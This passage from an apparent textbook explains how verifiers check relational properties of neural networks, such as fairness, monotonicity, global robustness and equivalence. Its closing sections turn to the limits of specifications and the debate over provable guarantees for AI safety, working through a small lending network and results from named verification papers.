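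In the cGAN benchmark, a generator network produces a camera image of a vehicle at a requested distance, and a second network estimates the distance from the image. The specification requires the two distances to be close. A proof shows that the networks are consistent with each other, but both could be wrong about how far away the vehicle appears.

### Sentences and their embeddings

A text classifier usually works with an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model computes from a sentence. The safeNLP benchmark is for verifying two small classifiers of this kind. One detects whether users are asking if they are talking to a machine, since a chatbot may be legally required to answer truthfully. The other detects medical questions, which a chatbot may have to handle with special care. Each classifier takes 30 numbers as input and has one hidden layer of 128 neurons.

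Its designers constructed the specifications in four steps:

1. They took a sentence that the classifier should detect.
2. They generated variants with the same meaning by changing characters and words and by having a language model rephrase the sentence.
3. They computed the embeddings of all the variants.
4. They drew the smallest box that contains these embeddings, and required the classifier to detect every point in it.

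α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck decided all 1,080 instances, proving 418 and finding violations in 662. The violation rate is 61 percent, even though the designers had trained the classifiers to withstand attacks inside such boxes.

This rate doesn't measure how often the classifiers misjudge real sentences. A box in 30 dimensions has 2³⁰ corners, more than a billion, and a few dozen variants occupy only a tiny part of it. The rest may contain embeddings of unrelated sentences, which the classifier is right to reject, and points that do not correspond to any sentence. The solver returns a violation as 30 numbers, and there is no general way to turn them back into text. Cordeiro and colleagues use the term "embedding gap" for this mismatch between real objects and the vectors that represent them.

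A proof that the classifier detects every point in a box covers only sentences whose embeddings fall inside the box, and a new way of asking the same question may fall outside. The verifier cannot rule this out, because the language model that computes the embeddings is not part of the query. Developers could estimate how often it happens by writing new variants of each sentence and counting how many fall outside the box.

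## Specifications that compare two or more runs

A lender may want to know whether a higher credit score can ever lower an applicant's chances, or whether a retrained network still makes the same decisions as the old one. Checking either requires comparing at least two runs. Researchers call such specifications relational, or hyperproperties. Individual fairness is one of them, and the others can reuse most of its SMT query, which encodes two copies of the network.

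### What changes in the query

*SMiLE* (Francobaldi, Lombardi and Lodi, 2025) writes relational specifications in a common form, in which the outputs f(x₁), …, f(xₖ) must satisfy a condition R whenever the inputs x₁, …, xₖ satisfy a condition Q. The counterexample query therefore consists of Q, the negation of R, and one set of network equations for each run. For the lender's network, y = ReLU(x + 2p − 5) − 1, the input bounds stay the same and only Q and R change.

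| Specification | Relation between the inputs | Violation |
|---|---|---|
| Individual fairness | x = x′ and p ≠ p′ | different decisions |
| Monotonicity in the score | x ≤ x′ and p = p′ | y > y′ |
| Global robustness of the decision | x and x′ differ by at most δ, p = p′ | different decisions |
| Global robustness of the output | x and x′ differ by at most δ, p = p′ | y and y′ differ by more than τ |
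| Equivalence with a second network | x = x′ and p = p′ | different decisions, or outputs that differ by more than τ |

In the last row, y′ comes from the second network, so the query contains two different networks instead of two copies of one.

### Monotonicity

For monotonicity, the solver looks for two applicants from the same group where the one with the higher score gets the lower output. There are four cases:

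- If both neurons are inactive, both outputs are −1.
- If only the second neuron is active, y is −1 and y′ is higher.
- The first neuron cannot be the only active one, because x + 2p > 5 and x′ + 2p ≤ 5 would contradict x ≤ x′.
- If both are active, y − y′ = x − x′, which is at most zero.

The solver returns UNSAT, so this network is monotone in the score even though it treats the two groups differently.

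The condition p = p′ is easy to leave out. *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (Boetius and Leue, 2023) compares pairs in which one chosen input increases, but its formula does not hold the other inputs equal. The lender's network would fail that version because a member of group 1 with a score of 5 gets an output of 1, while a member of group 0 with a score of 6 gets 0. Only a network whose output depends on nothing except the chosen input could pass.

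Monotonicity is useful when people know the direction of an effect but not its size. Ladner and colleagues describe the NN4Sys benchmark, in which some networks estimate how many database records match a search. For these networks, a larger input must produce a larger estimate.

Dividing the input space works well here, even though the two applicants may be far apart. If the output never decreases as the score rises from 0 to 5 or from 5 to 10, it cannot be lower at 8 than at 3, because the output at 5 is at least the output at 3 and at most the output at 8. The ranges must share an endpoint. With whole-number ranges such as 1 to 10 and 11 to 20, separate checks would miss a drop from 10 to 11.

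Monotonicity could be written as a single-run specification. A ReLU network is linear for each pattern of active neurons, so its output never falls as an input increases if the slope for that input is at least zero in every pattern. VNN-LIB cannot yet express slopes, but Roy and colleagues mention a proposal to add derivatives.

### Global robustness and the decision boundary

Global robustness, unlike local robustness, requires that small changes to the input never change the decision anywhere in the input space. The lender's network fails this requirement with δ = 0.1. Two members of group 0 with scores of 5.95 and 6.05 get outputs of −0.05 and 0.05, so the lender refuses one and approves the other. The network also fails with any smaller δ, because there are always two scores within δ of each other on either side of 6.

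Boetius and Leue point out that if any two inputs within δ of each other must get the same decision, only a network that gives every input the same decision can meet the requirement. A straight line between two inputs with different decisions can be divided into steps no longer than δ. The decision has to change during at least one step, and the two ends of that step violate the requirement. For example, going from a score of 0 to a score of 10 takes 100 steps if δ = 0.1. The argument applies whenever inputs vary continuously. It doesn't apply to whole-number scores if δ is below 1, but then the requirement compares each applicant only with identical ones.

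Relaxed fairness has the same problem. Suppose two people count as similar if they differ in sex, their ages are at most five years apart and everything else is equal. A fair network must give a 30-year-old woman the same decision as a 35-year-old man, who must get the same decision as a 40-year-old woman, and so on. The decision therefore cannot depend on age, although it can still depend on income, because similar people must have the same income. Basic fairness avoids this problem because every compared pair shares all unprotected attributes, so no chain of pairs connects people whose unprotected attributes differ.

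Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, note that CertiFair handles the decision boundary by dividing the input space by category, so that a decision may change only when a categorical value changes. If CertiFair's tolerance covers every numerical attribute, then the decisions of the Compas network it proved fair don't depend on any of those attributes. They describe Fairify in the same way, but Fairify also divides numerical attributes, and its basic query avoids the boundary problem because it has no tolerance.

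### Allowing changes near the boundary

Limiting the change in the output instead of the decision can make global robustness achievable. In the lender's network, the outputs for two applicants from the same group never differ by more than their scores do. With δ = 0.1, the query is therefore UNSAT for τ = 0.1 and SAT for τ = 0.05. This version suits controllers. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of adaptive cruise control, which should not respond very differently to similar surroundings.

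A limit on the output also protects decisions away from the boundary. If an applicant's output is more than τ from zero, no change of up to δ in the score can reverse the decision. An applicant from group 0 with a score of 6.3 has this guarantee, but one with 6.05 does not.

Boetius and Leue also describe a version with an extra class, which the network assigns to inputs where it is not robust. The requirement ignores any pair that includes an input in this class. For example, the lender could send scores from 5.9 to 6.1 in group 0 to a human reviewer. A change of 0.1 could then no longer turn an approval into a refusal, or a refusal into an approval.

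Athavale and colleagues' specification compares two similar inputs only if the network's confidence in at least one of them, meaning the probability it assigns to the class it predicts, exceeds a threshold κ. In the lender's network with δ = 0.5, two similar applicants with different decisions have outputs within 0.5 of zero. The sigmoid converts these to confidences of at most about 0.62, so the query is UNSAT for κ = 0.63. For κ = 0.6 it is SAT, and the solver might return scores of 6.45 and 5.95.

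The same threshold can hide discrimination. All unfair pairs in the lender's network have outputs between −2 and 2, so their confidence is at most 0.88. With κ = 0.89, the fairness query is UNSAT. The lender would have a proof of confidence-based fairness, even though members of group 0 still need two more points than members of group 1.

A confidence threshold can also exclude everyone. Athavale and colleagues acknowledge that a network with low confidence passes without being tested, and this may have happened in their own experiments, which used the solver Marabou on four networks with up to 50 neurons. For the German credit network, they found counterexamples at thresholds below 0.7 and conclude that it is robust at all input distances when the threshold is 0.75 or higher. The largest distance they tested was 1, which includes every pair of applicants if all inputs lie between 0 and 1.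 In that case, if a single applicant had a confidence above 0.75, the network would have to give everyone else the same decision. The counterexamples show that it gives applicants different decisions, so the proof would cover no applicants, because none could have a confidence above 0.75.

They also proved the census and law school networks robust above a threshold of 0.5. With two classes, the more likely one always has a probability of at least 0.5, so this threshold excludes only exact ties, and the boundary argument applies again. Either these networks give almost everyone the same decision, or the tested distances were too small to connect people in different categories. The census network is right 77 percent of the time, little better than predicting a low income for everyone.

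Their fairness result for Compas is more informative. With ethnicity as the protected attribute, Marabou found a counterexample for a confidence threshold of 0.99 in 26 seconds and proved fairness for 0.999 in almost three hours. The network's actual confidence on the counterexample was 0.969, so changing the ethnicity can reverse even a high-confidence decision. It remains open whether this can also happen at confidence levels between 0.969 and 0.999.

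This gap exists because the solver needs an approximation of the softmax function. With two classes, the threshold is a linear condition: the two values before the softmax must differ by more than ln(κ/(1 − κ)). With n classes, Athavale and colleagues use an approximation whose error can reach

(n − 2) / (√(n − 1) + 1)²

plus a small amount for approximating the sigmoid. The error is about 0.17 for three classes, 0.33 for five and 0.5 for ten. To certify a threshold κ, they have to run the query at κ minus the error, and their soundness proof requires a confidence above 0.5 in the approximate network. With ten classes, κ would have to be at least 1, so the method could not certify an ordinary digit classifier. They limit it to networks with two to five outputs.

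### Equivalence of two networks

Engineers often replace a network with a slightly different one, for instance after retraining or after quantisation, which stores the weights with less precision. An equivalence query gives both networks the same input and searches for a difference in their outputs.

Suppose the lender's retrained network is y′ = ReLU(x + 1.9p − 5) − 1. Its output never differs from the old network's by more than 0.1, so the query with τ = 0.1 is UNSAT. But the cut-off for group 1 has moved from 4 to 4.1, so the new network refuses a group 1 applicant with a score of 4.05 whom the old one approved, and the query about decisions is SAT. Both networks receive the same input, so any division of the input space is safe as long as the cells cover all of it.

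Equivalence queries could also check Fairify's heuristic pruning, which removes neurons that seem inactive but are not proven to be. If a solver proved that the pruned and original networks make the same decisions throughout a cell, a fairness proof for the pruned network would also hold for the original there. This query contains one full network and one pruned network, so it may be easier to solve than a fairness query with two full copies.

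### Merging the runs into one network

Existing robustness verifiers rejected Biswas and Rajan's fairness queries only because of their form. PyFair removes that obstacle by merging the copies of the network into one. Researchers call this technique self-composition and the merged network a product network.

Boetius and Leue extend the idea to other relational specifications. They add a generator and a checker, much like the extra networks in the drone and slanted-digit benchmarks. The generator produces all the inputs to be compared, each input goes through its own copy of the network, and the checker computes a number that is negative exactly when the inputs and outputs violate the specification.

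For monotonicity, the generator orders any two scores a and b as x = min(a, b) and x′ = max(a, b). ReLUs can do this exactly, since max(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) + b and min(a, b) = a − ReLU(a − b). The checker computes y′ − y, so the verifier only has to decide whether a single output can be negative when the inputs lie in a box.

For fairness, the checker can compute

max(min(y, y′), min(−y, −y′))

This is positive if the outputs have the same sign and negative if they have opposite signs. At x = 5, the lender's outputs are −1 and 1, and the result is −1. An output of exactly zero counts as agreeing with either sign, which is the same small gap as in the Fairify formula.

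The specification holds for the original network exactly when the combined network never produces a negative number. Boetius and Leue ran no experiments, but the fairness experiments with CertiFair and α,β-CROWN used merged networks successfully. Robustness verifiers can therefore check fairness if someone rewrites the query and the verifier supports the operations in the combined network.

### What merging loses

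Roy and colleagues object to merging for two reasons. The merged file is not the one people deploy, so a mistake in merging could produce a proof about the wrong network. Merging also prevents the solver from sharing bounds between the copies, because the solver processes them as one large network instead of the same network twice.

The connection between the copies matters most when the compared inputs are close together. For global robustness of the lender's output for group 0 with δ = 0.1, for example, interval bounds put each output between −1 and 4, which allows a difference of 5. But the two weighted sums can differ by at most 0.1, and a ReLU never increases the difference between two numbers. The outputs therefore differ by at most 0.1, and a verifier that tracks this difference can prove robustness for τ = 0.1 without splitting any cases.

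RaVeN, an earlier verifier, computes bounds on such differences for every neuron. These bounds can be too loose to settle a query, so Fukuda and colleagues combine RaVeN with branch and bound in SABRE. SABRE splits on which of the two runs has the larger weighted sum at a neuron, whereas most verifiers split on whether the neuron is active.

If two sums differ by between −0.1 and 0.1, the linear bounds on the outputs allow a difference of up to 0.05 in either direction even when the sums are equal, although equal sums always give equal outputs. Once SABRE assumes that the first sum is at least as large as the second, the difference in outputs must lie between zero and the difference in sums, which removes the error. SABRE chooses which neuron to split by estimating how much each possible split would tighten the bounds on the final output.

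Fukuda and colleagues tested SABRE on 817 global robustness problems, with time limits from seven minutes to two hours. The table shows how many problems RaVeN solved and how many more each splitting method solved. For splitting on individual neurons, it shows the better of two variants.

| Networks | Problems | Solved by RaVeN | Added by SABRE | Added by splitting individual neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
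| ACAS Xu | 230 | 42 | 67 | 12 |
| MNIST, fully connected | 156 | 31 | 54 | 27 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 156 | 23 | 27 | 8 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 158 | 10 | 23 | 31 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 117 | 9 | 33 | 24 |

RaVeN and SABRE together solved 319 problems, or 39 percent. SABRE did worse than the best alternative on CIFAR-10, mainly when the two inputs had to be very close. With a distance of 1/256, SABRE added five solutions and the best alternative added 16, but with 3/256, SABRE added eight and the alternatives added four. Fukuda and colleagues attribute SABRE's weaker results on CIFAR-10 to the larger number of undecided neurons in that network.

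Knowing which sum is larger doesn't show whether either neuron is active, so SABRE may never reach a verdict even with unlimited time. The image problems, though called global, only compare pairs inside a box around one image, in which each pixel can change by at most 12/256.

### Two networks in VNN-LIB 2.0

Version 1.0 of VNN-LIB allowed one network with one input and one output. Version 2.0 lets a query declare several networks, and an "equal-to" statement tells the solver that two declarations refer to the same model file. After a line with the language version, the lender's fairness query could read:

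```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))
(declare-network f2
  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input X2 real [2])
  (declare-output Y2 real [1]))

(assert (>= X[0] 0.0))
(assert (<= X[0] 10.0))
(assert (== X[0] X2[0]))
(assert (== X[1] 0.0))
(assert (== X2[1] 1.0))
(assert (or (and (<= Y[0] 0.0) (> Y2[0] 0.0))
            (and (> Y[0] 0.0) (<= Y2[0] 0.0))))
```

X[0] is the first applicant's score and X[1] is the protected attribute. As before, the first applicant is in group 0 and the second is in group 1. With the type "real", the solver can treat the network as exact arithmetic. The weights don't appear because the user supplies the model file separately.

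For monotonicity, we would give the second score its own limits and require X[0] <= X2[0]. We would also require both people to belong to the same group, which could be either one, and replace the last condition with Y[0] > Y2[0]. For equivalence, "isomorphic-to" means that two networks have the same structure but possibly different weights, as after retraining. Roy and colleagues expect sharing bounds between such networks to be much faster, but they give no measurements.

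VNN-COMP 2026 included 50 monotonicity queries on ACAS Xu networks and 50 queries about isomorphic networks. Ladner and colleagues report that all 50 monotonicity queries were violated. On the isomorphic networks, the best tool proved 46 queries and found violations in the other four. Their report does not describe the specifications behind either set, which limits the conclusions that can be drawn from these results.

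The monotonicity violations may not be faults. One small dip in the output is enough to violate the requirement, and for some ACAS Xu inputs monotonicity would be undesirable. For example, the angles −π and π both mean that the intruder is directly behind, so they should produce the same score. A score that never decreased as the angle rose from −π to π would then have to be constant, ignoring the intruder's direction. The 46 proofs are more encouraging because they show that tools can prove specifications about two networks as well as refute them. The strength of those proofs depends on how much the specifications allow the networks to differ.

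### Building the specification into the network

Francobaldi and colleagues change the network to make a relational specification easier to prove. Their design, SMiLE, has a large main network h, two small networks that compute a lower and an upper limit for h's output, and a simple last layer g. If h's output falls outside the limits, SMiLE passes the nearest limit to g instead.

The search for violations ignores h and allows any value between the limits. This is sound, because the value that reaches g always lies between them. It also makes the search independent of the size of h. Training then has three stages:

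1. SMiLE trains all parts to predict well and keeps the lower limit below the upper one.
2. An optimisation solver searches for a pair of inputs that violates the specification. Training continues with a penalty for that pair, and the solver looks for a new one when the network has resolved it.
3. SMiLE adjusts only the small networks and the last layer until the solver proves that no violation remains.

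The guarantee limits the main network's influence because of how Francobaldi and colleagues set up the search. The solver chooses a value between the limits separately for each run, even if both runs have the same input. Monotonicity requires that the first output not exceed the second, so for identical inputs every value between the limits must give the same output. The main network then has no influence, and the proved network is effectively one of the small ones. For global robustness, the main network can change the output by at most τ at any input.

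Simpler designs can also ensure monotonicity by restricting the weights. In the lender's network, every weight between the score and the output is positive, so the network is monotone in the score and no solver is needed to verify it.

In the experiments, every SMiLE network ended with a proof that no violations remained. The specifications were monotonicity on nine artificial functions, global robustness on the MNIST task of recognising zeros, and individual fairness on three datasets. For δ = 0.1, the table compares SMiLE's average over three values of τ with CROWN-IBP, a training method designed for robustness.

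| | SMiLE | CROWN-IBP |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on unchanged images | 95.87% | 99.60% |
| Provably correct under any allowed change | 90.57% | 99.00% |
| Time to classify and certify the test images | 0.03 seconds | 11.20 seconds |

About nine in ten MNIST digits are not zeros, so a network that always answered "not a zero" would do about as well as SMiLE on the second measure. SMiLE's advantage is speed. Its guarantee covers the whole input space, so certifying a new image only requires checking whether the output is more than τ from zero, while CROWN-IBP has to compute new bounds for each image.

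In the fairness experiments, SMiLE was more accurate than CertiFair, and its output generally changed no more than CertiFair's when a person's race was changed in the test data. Limiting this change does not guarantee equal decisions near the cut-off of zero. But with a limit of 0.2, a lender could send everyone whose output is within 0.2 of the cut-off to a human reviewer, and changing an applicant's race could then never turn an automatic approval into an automatic refusal.

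## Specifications that this form cannot express

The queries so far differ in what they compare, but they all have the same logical form. Roy and colleagues define it exactly for VNN-LIB 2.0. The conditions contain no quantifiers ("for all" or "there exists"), and the solver decides whether some choice of inputs satisfies all of them together. For k runs of a network f, the question is whether

there exist x₁, …, xₖ such that φ(x₁, …, xₖ, f(x₁), …, f(xₖ))

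The condition φ can combine arithmetic comparisons with "and" and "or", and the person writing the query fixes k in advance. A solver can therefore refute a requirement only by finding k inputs that violate it. Some requirements cannot be refuted this way, either because they concern how often something happens or because violating them means that every alternative open to someone fails. For other requirements, nobody knows how to write φ.

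### Group fairness and failure rates

Group fairness compares how often two groups get a favourable decision. Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues (2017), in *Quantifying Program Bias*, write it for a hiring program as

Pr(hired | minority) / Pr(hired | not minority) > 1 − ε

With ε = 0.2, this is essentially the "80 percent rule", a US guideline on discrimination in hiring.

Suppose the scores of the lender's applicants are spread evenly from 0 to 10 in both groups. The lender approves 40 percent of group 0 and 60 percent of group 1. The ratio of these rates is 0.67, so the network fails the 80 percent rule. If group 0's scores are instead spread evenly from 5 to 10, the lender approves 80 percent of group 0, the ratio rises to 1.33, and the same network passes. The result therefore depends on the whole population and cannot be determined from any pair of applicants. The verifier needs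 a population model, which gives the probability of each kind of applicant.

Albarghouthi and colleagues' tool, FairSquare, treats these probabilities as volumes. For example, the minority applicants whom the program hires occupy a region in the space of attributes, and their probability is the volume of that region, weighted so that likelier parts count more. This weighted volume is easy to compute for a box but hard for most other shapes, so FairSquare uses an SMT solver to find boxes that fit inside the region. Each solution describes a whole box of applicants instead of a single applicant.

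For example, suppose two attributes are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and a program hires everyone whose two values add up to at most 1. The region of people hired is a triangle with area 0.5. A square with sides of 0.5 fits inside it, which gives a lower bound of 0.25. Adding two squares with sides of 0.25 raises the bound to 0.375, and adding four with sides of 0.125 raises it to 0.4375. Boxes in the other half of the space give an upper bound in the same way. FairSquare adds boxes until the bounds show whether the ratio is above or below the threshold.

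One hiring program in the FairSquare paper selects applicants who attended a top-five college or have enough experience for their college's rank. It never reads an applicant's ethnicity, so it satisfies the basic definition of individual fairness. But in the population model, minority applicants tend to come from lower-ranked colleges, and FairSquare shows that the ratio is below 0.9. When the program gives experience five times as much weight, FairSquare proves that the ratio is above 0.9. The lender with the second population satisfies group fairness but not individual fairness, so neither requirement implies the other.

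Filling a region with boxes is slow. According to Bastani, Zhang and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration*, the largest network in FairSquare's benchmark had 37 parameters. Their own tool, VeriFair, draws random applicants from the population model, runs the network on them and counts the favourable decisions. Its guarantee comes from a concentration inequality, which limits how far an estimate is likely to be from the truth. The simplest one, Hoeffding's inequality, states that after n independent samples, an estimated rate is wrong by more than t with probability at most

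2e^(−2nt²)

About 18,400 samples are enough to estimate a rate to within one percentage point with 95 percent confidence. Reducing the chance of a larger error to one in ten billion takes about 118,600 samples, only about six times as many. The number of samples grows faster with precision, since halving the margin of error t requires four times as many. Unlike the margin of error in Themis, this bound doesn't shrink to zero when none of the sampled decisions is a violation.

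VeriFair uses a variant of this inequality that remains valid if the tool keeps sampling until the answer is clear. If the true ratio lies exactly on the threshold, VeriFair may never stop. Bastani and colleagues tested it on sketch-classification networks with about 16 million parameters, and it reached a verdict in 697 seconds with an error probability of one in ten billion. VeriFair needs only the network's outputs, so a larger network only increases the time to run each sample. However, the error probability covers only sampling error. If the population model is wrong, the verdict can be wrong however many samples VeriFair takes.

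The same methods work for failure rates, where the requirement is

Pr(f(x) violates Q) ≤ δ

If the inputs are whole numbers or categories and all are equally likely, the rate is the number of solutions to the counterexample query divided by the number of possible inputs. With whole-number scores from 0 to 10, the lender treats the groups differently at 5 and 6, which are two of the 11 scores, or 18 percent. An ordinary solver stops at the first solution it finds. Some solvers count all solutions, but this is generally much harder than finding one. FairQuant's percentages are bounds on a rate of this kind.

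A guarantee that the failure rate is small is weaker than UNSAT, because it allows some violations. It may still be more useful if no training method can eliminate every violation from the network.

### Recourse

A refused applicant has recourse if some affordable change would lead to approval. A lender might want this to be true of everyone it refuses:

for all x with f(x) ≤ 0, there exists x′ with cost(x, x′) ≤ c and f(x′) > 0

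A violation is an applicant for whom every feasible change fails. The counterexample query would therefore contain a "for all" quantifier, which VNN-LIB does not allow. Some SMT solvers, including Z3, accept such formulas, but the formulas are usually much harder to solve.

For one known applicant, the solver only has to search the changes the applicant can make for one that leads to approval. SAT is then the desired result, because the solution is a change the lender can recommend. Suppose applicants can raise their scores by up to three points and cannot change their group. A member of group 0 with a score of 5 can reach 7, which the lender approves. One with a score of 2 can reach only 5, so the solver returns UNSAT, which proves that this applicant has no recourse.

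To cover all applicants at once, we can replace "there exists" with a finite list of changes a₁, …, aₘ. The query then asks for an applicant x with

f(x) ≤ 0 and f(x + a₁) ≤ 0 and … and f(x + aₘ) ≤ 0

This needs m + 1 copies of the network but no quantifiers. UNSAT proves that everyone the lender refuses has recourse, as long as each listed change is feasible. SAT may only mean that the list is too short. In the lender example, the single change "add three points" is enough, because a higher score never hurts. The query is SAT, and the people without recourse are the members of group 0 with scores up to 3 and the members of group 1 with scores up to 1. The two-point advantage therefore affects who has recourse as well as who gets a loan.

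A second network g could also propose the changes. The solver would then check that f(g(x)) > 0 and cost(x, g(x)) ≤ c for every refused applicant x, using the same kind of combined network as the slanted-digit benchmark. A violation shows that g's proposal fails at least one of these conditions for some applicant, though a different change might still satisfy both.

### Behaviour over unlimited time

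A controller usually has to keep a system safe at every future step. If sₜ is the state at step t, u the controller and d the function that computes the next state, the requirement is

for all t ≥ 0, sₜ is safe, where sₜ₊₁ = d(sₜ, u(sₜ))

A query with k copies of the controller can check only the first k steps. To cover all steps, the usual solution is an invariant, a set of safe states that contains every starting state and that no step leaves. Queries about a single step are enough to check an invariant, as in the cersyve benchmark, where the safety certificates are learned invariants.

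A vehicle is at distance x from a wall. At each step it moves forward by its speed v, and then the controller halves the speed, so x′ = x − v and v′ = v/2. The vehicle is safe while x ≥ 0. That condition is not an invariant, because a vehicle with x = 1 and v = 10 is safe now but hits the wall at the next step. The condition x ≥ 2v is an invariant. If it holds, then x′ is at least 2v − v = v, which equals 2v′, so it holds at the next step too. Every vehicle that starts with x ≥ 2v therefore stays safe.

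The solver can check the invariant x ≥ 2v once someone has proposed it, but the query cannot express the problem of finding such an invariant ("there exists a set I such that for all states …"). A failed check also does not prove that the system is unsafe. For example, x ≥ 0 fails as an invariant, but a vehicle that starts at x = 100 with v = 40 is still safe.

*Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026), a research plan of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), proposes that AI systems search for such certificates, which are often neural networks, and that a small trusted program check them. The proposal relies on certificates taking much less computation to check than to find. It also includes certificates that can bound the probability that a system with random behaviour ever reaches a bad state.

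### Describing the inputs that occur in reality

Requirements on what a network perceives are hard to write down because of their first half. A car manufacturer might want

for all x, if x is an image of a pedestrian, then f(x) = "pedestrian"

A box of pixel values can't express the condition "this image shows a pedestrian". A box large enough to contain every such image also contains nearly every other image, including images of empty roads, where the network should not report a pedestrian. An exact formula for the condition would itself be a perfect pedestrian detector, which would make the network unnecessary.

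Cordeiro and colleagues call the inputs that a network encounters in operation the data manifold. A specification should cover only these inputs, since there is no reason to require any particular behaviour on others. The usual substitutes for the manifold are small boxes around known images, which leave out some of it, and separate ranges for each attribute, which include inputs outside it.

Excluding meaningless inputs can take a lot of computation. A query can require a yes/no attribute to be exactly 0 or 1, but each such "or" makes the query harder to solve, and the computation needed grows quickly for categories with many options. Cordeiro and colleagues note that people therefore usually allow any number from 0 to 1.

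Constraints between attributes can remove many impossible inputs. Suppose a lender's applicants are between 20 and 60 years old and have between 0 and 40 years of work experience. If nobody starts work before 16, experience can be at most age minus 16. This inequality removes about 40 percent of the box, but it helps only in the final query because interval bounds like Fairify's do not capture relations between attributes. Such constraints also exclude only impossible inputs, so the 89-year-olds who work 59 hours a week in Fairify's printed counterexample would remain.

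When nobody can write the constraints, a network can learn them from data. One option is a generator, as in the benchmarks with slanted digits and camera images. Another is a network r that scores how realistic an input is, with the condition r(x) ≥ τ added to the query. But r will make mistakes, and the solver can return any input that satisfies the query, including one that r wrongly accepts. If the network under test behaves well on all realistic inputs, every violation the solver finds will be an unrealistic input that r wrongly accepted. A proof also doesn't cover realistic inputs that r rejects, and the network may fail on those.

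Another option is to specify the whole system instead of the network. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, point out that engineers can define safety for a vehicle even if they cannot define correct object detection. "The vehicle never touches a pedestrian" can be expressed using only positions and distances. But to prove it, a verifier needs a model of how pedestrians move and what the camera records, so the difficulty shifts from writing the specification to building that model.

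### Harmlessness and honesty

For a language model, the requirement people care about might be

for all prompts x, the response f(x) is not harmful

Dalrymple and colleagues explain why "harmful" is hard to express as a formula. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the world, such as who follows it and in what circumstances, and people disagree about whether borderline cases count as harm. A developer could instead require that the model never give advice it believes to be harmful, but this requires a reliable way of reading beliefs from a network. VNN-LIB 2.0 allows conditions on hidden neurons, so researchers could write this requirement as a query if they knew which neurons represented the belief. The query's value would depend on whether they had identified the right neurons.

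What a solver can check is a proxy, a precise condition that usually goes along with the intended behaviour.

| Intended behaviour | A proxy with a formula | How a response can satisfy the proxy and still be bad |
|---|---|---|
| No harmful advice | the response contains no word from a fixed list | it describes a dangerous mixture in other words |
| No harmful advice | a second network scores the response below a threshold | the second network misjudges it |
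| No lying | the response contradicts nothing in a fixed database | it is false about something else, or misleads by leaving facts out |

A proof for the second proxy would cover every prompt in the allowed set, but it would be about the scoring network, not harm itself. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a proxy can track harm well in ordinary use and stop doing so once a system optimises for it (Goodhart's law). Training a model until a verifier accepts it optimises for the proxy in this way.

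Honesty also differs from truth, because a person can repeat a mistake in good faith or mislead with true statements. *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) defines a system as safe if it never makes a false claim. It defines trust as the assumption that the system is safe, and artificial general intelligence as always matching or exceeding human capability, and it proves that the three are incompatible. The result depends on "never" and "always", so it does not rule out a system that is reliable on a limited set of questions. A system that never answers would meet this definition of safety, so meeting it is not enough to make a system useful.

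Even a perfect formula for harm would be hard to fit into the query. A language model runs once for each token (a word or part of a word) it produces, so the query for a 200-token response needs 200 copies of the network. A conversation with no fixed length needs an invariant. Chatbots also usually sample their tokens at random, which makes the requirement probabilistic. Language models are also far larger than the networks in the verification experiments described so far.

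### The dispute over guaranteed safety

Dalrymple and colleagues nevertheless argue that developers of powerful AI systems should have to provide quantitative guarantees. Their approach has three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects
- a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or bounds the probability that it doesn't

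Fairify's proofs relate a network's inputs to its outputs, whereas the guarantees that Dalrymple and colleagues propose would relate inputs to outcomes in the world. Dalrymple and colleagues also rank possible versions of each part of such a guarantee. On their scales, a proof from a sound verifier is at level 9 of 10, but individual fairness would be at level 3 of 7 as a specification, alongside other handwritten rules for limited properties. Level 7 is a specification that captures everything people might want in every context.

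The main argument for guarantees is that testing can miss serious failures, particularly when people or other AI systems are trying to cause them. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its restrictions within a day of its release. Dalrymple and colleagues compare this with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better engineering theory later reduced the rate to less than 0.4 percent. The comparison supports theory and calculated safety margins more than it supports proofs, since bridge engineers don't prove that a bridge will stand.

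Critics object that a proof applies to a mathematical model and not to the world. Verification can show that a spacecraft's landing software meets its specification, but not that the spacecraft will land. They expect useful models of narrow situations, but not of the systems involved in the most serious threats, such as human bodies and societies. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* describes the modelling needed for biology as "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". An exact model would also need data about its starting conditions. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves note that whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that physics alone does not supply.

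Dalrymple and colleagues give three answers to the objection that the world is too complex. First, a guarantee can include the model's own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

This makes the guarantee accurate but can make it weak. A controller that acts once a second for a day takes n = 86,400 actions. An error rate of one in a million per action gives a guarantee of about 92 percent, and a rate of one in a thousand gives practically none.

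Their second answer is that if an AI could reliably carry out dangerous plans, this would show that accurate world models are possible. This is less convincing, because a plan has to work only once and the planner can correct it along the way, while a guarantee has to cover everything that might happen. Their third answer is that every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. That is true, but explicit assumptions can still be wrong.

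Dalrymple also argued in a 2026 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, that a world model has to support proofs of limited statements, not simulate the future. One such statement is that the probability of three hurricanes at once is below 1 percent. A proof about infection could similarly rely on an air gap between a laboratory and the public instead of a simulation of the virus in a human body. This answers the demand for complete simulations, but only where someone can find a simple barrier that makes the details irrelevant.

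The two sides often have different specifications in mind. "This DNA synthesiser never produces a sequence on this list" is a statement about a machine and a list, and Dalrymple and colleagues include blocking certain pathogens among their near-term goals. Verifying that "this synthesiser never produces anything harmful" would require the biology that the critics consider unattainable. In the interview, Dalrymple also favours narrow specifications. To protect people against a pandemic, he would verify that an automated factory makes only masks rather than try to verify that a genetic sequence is harmless.

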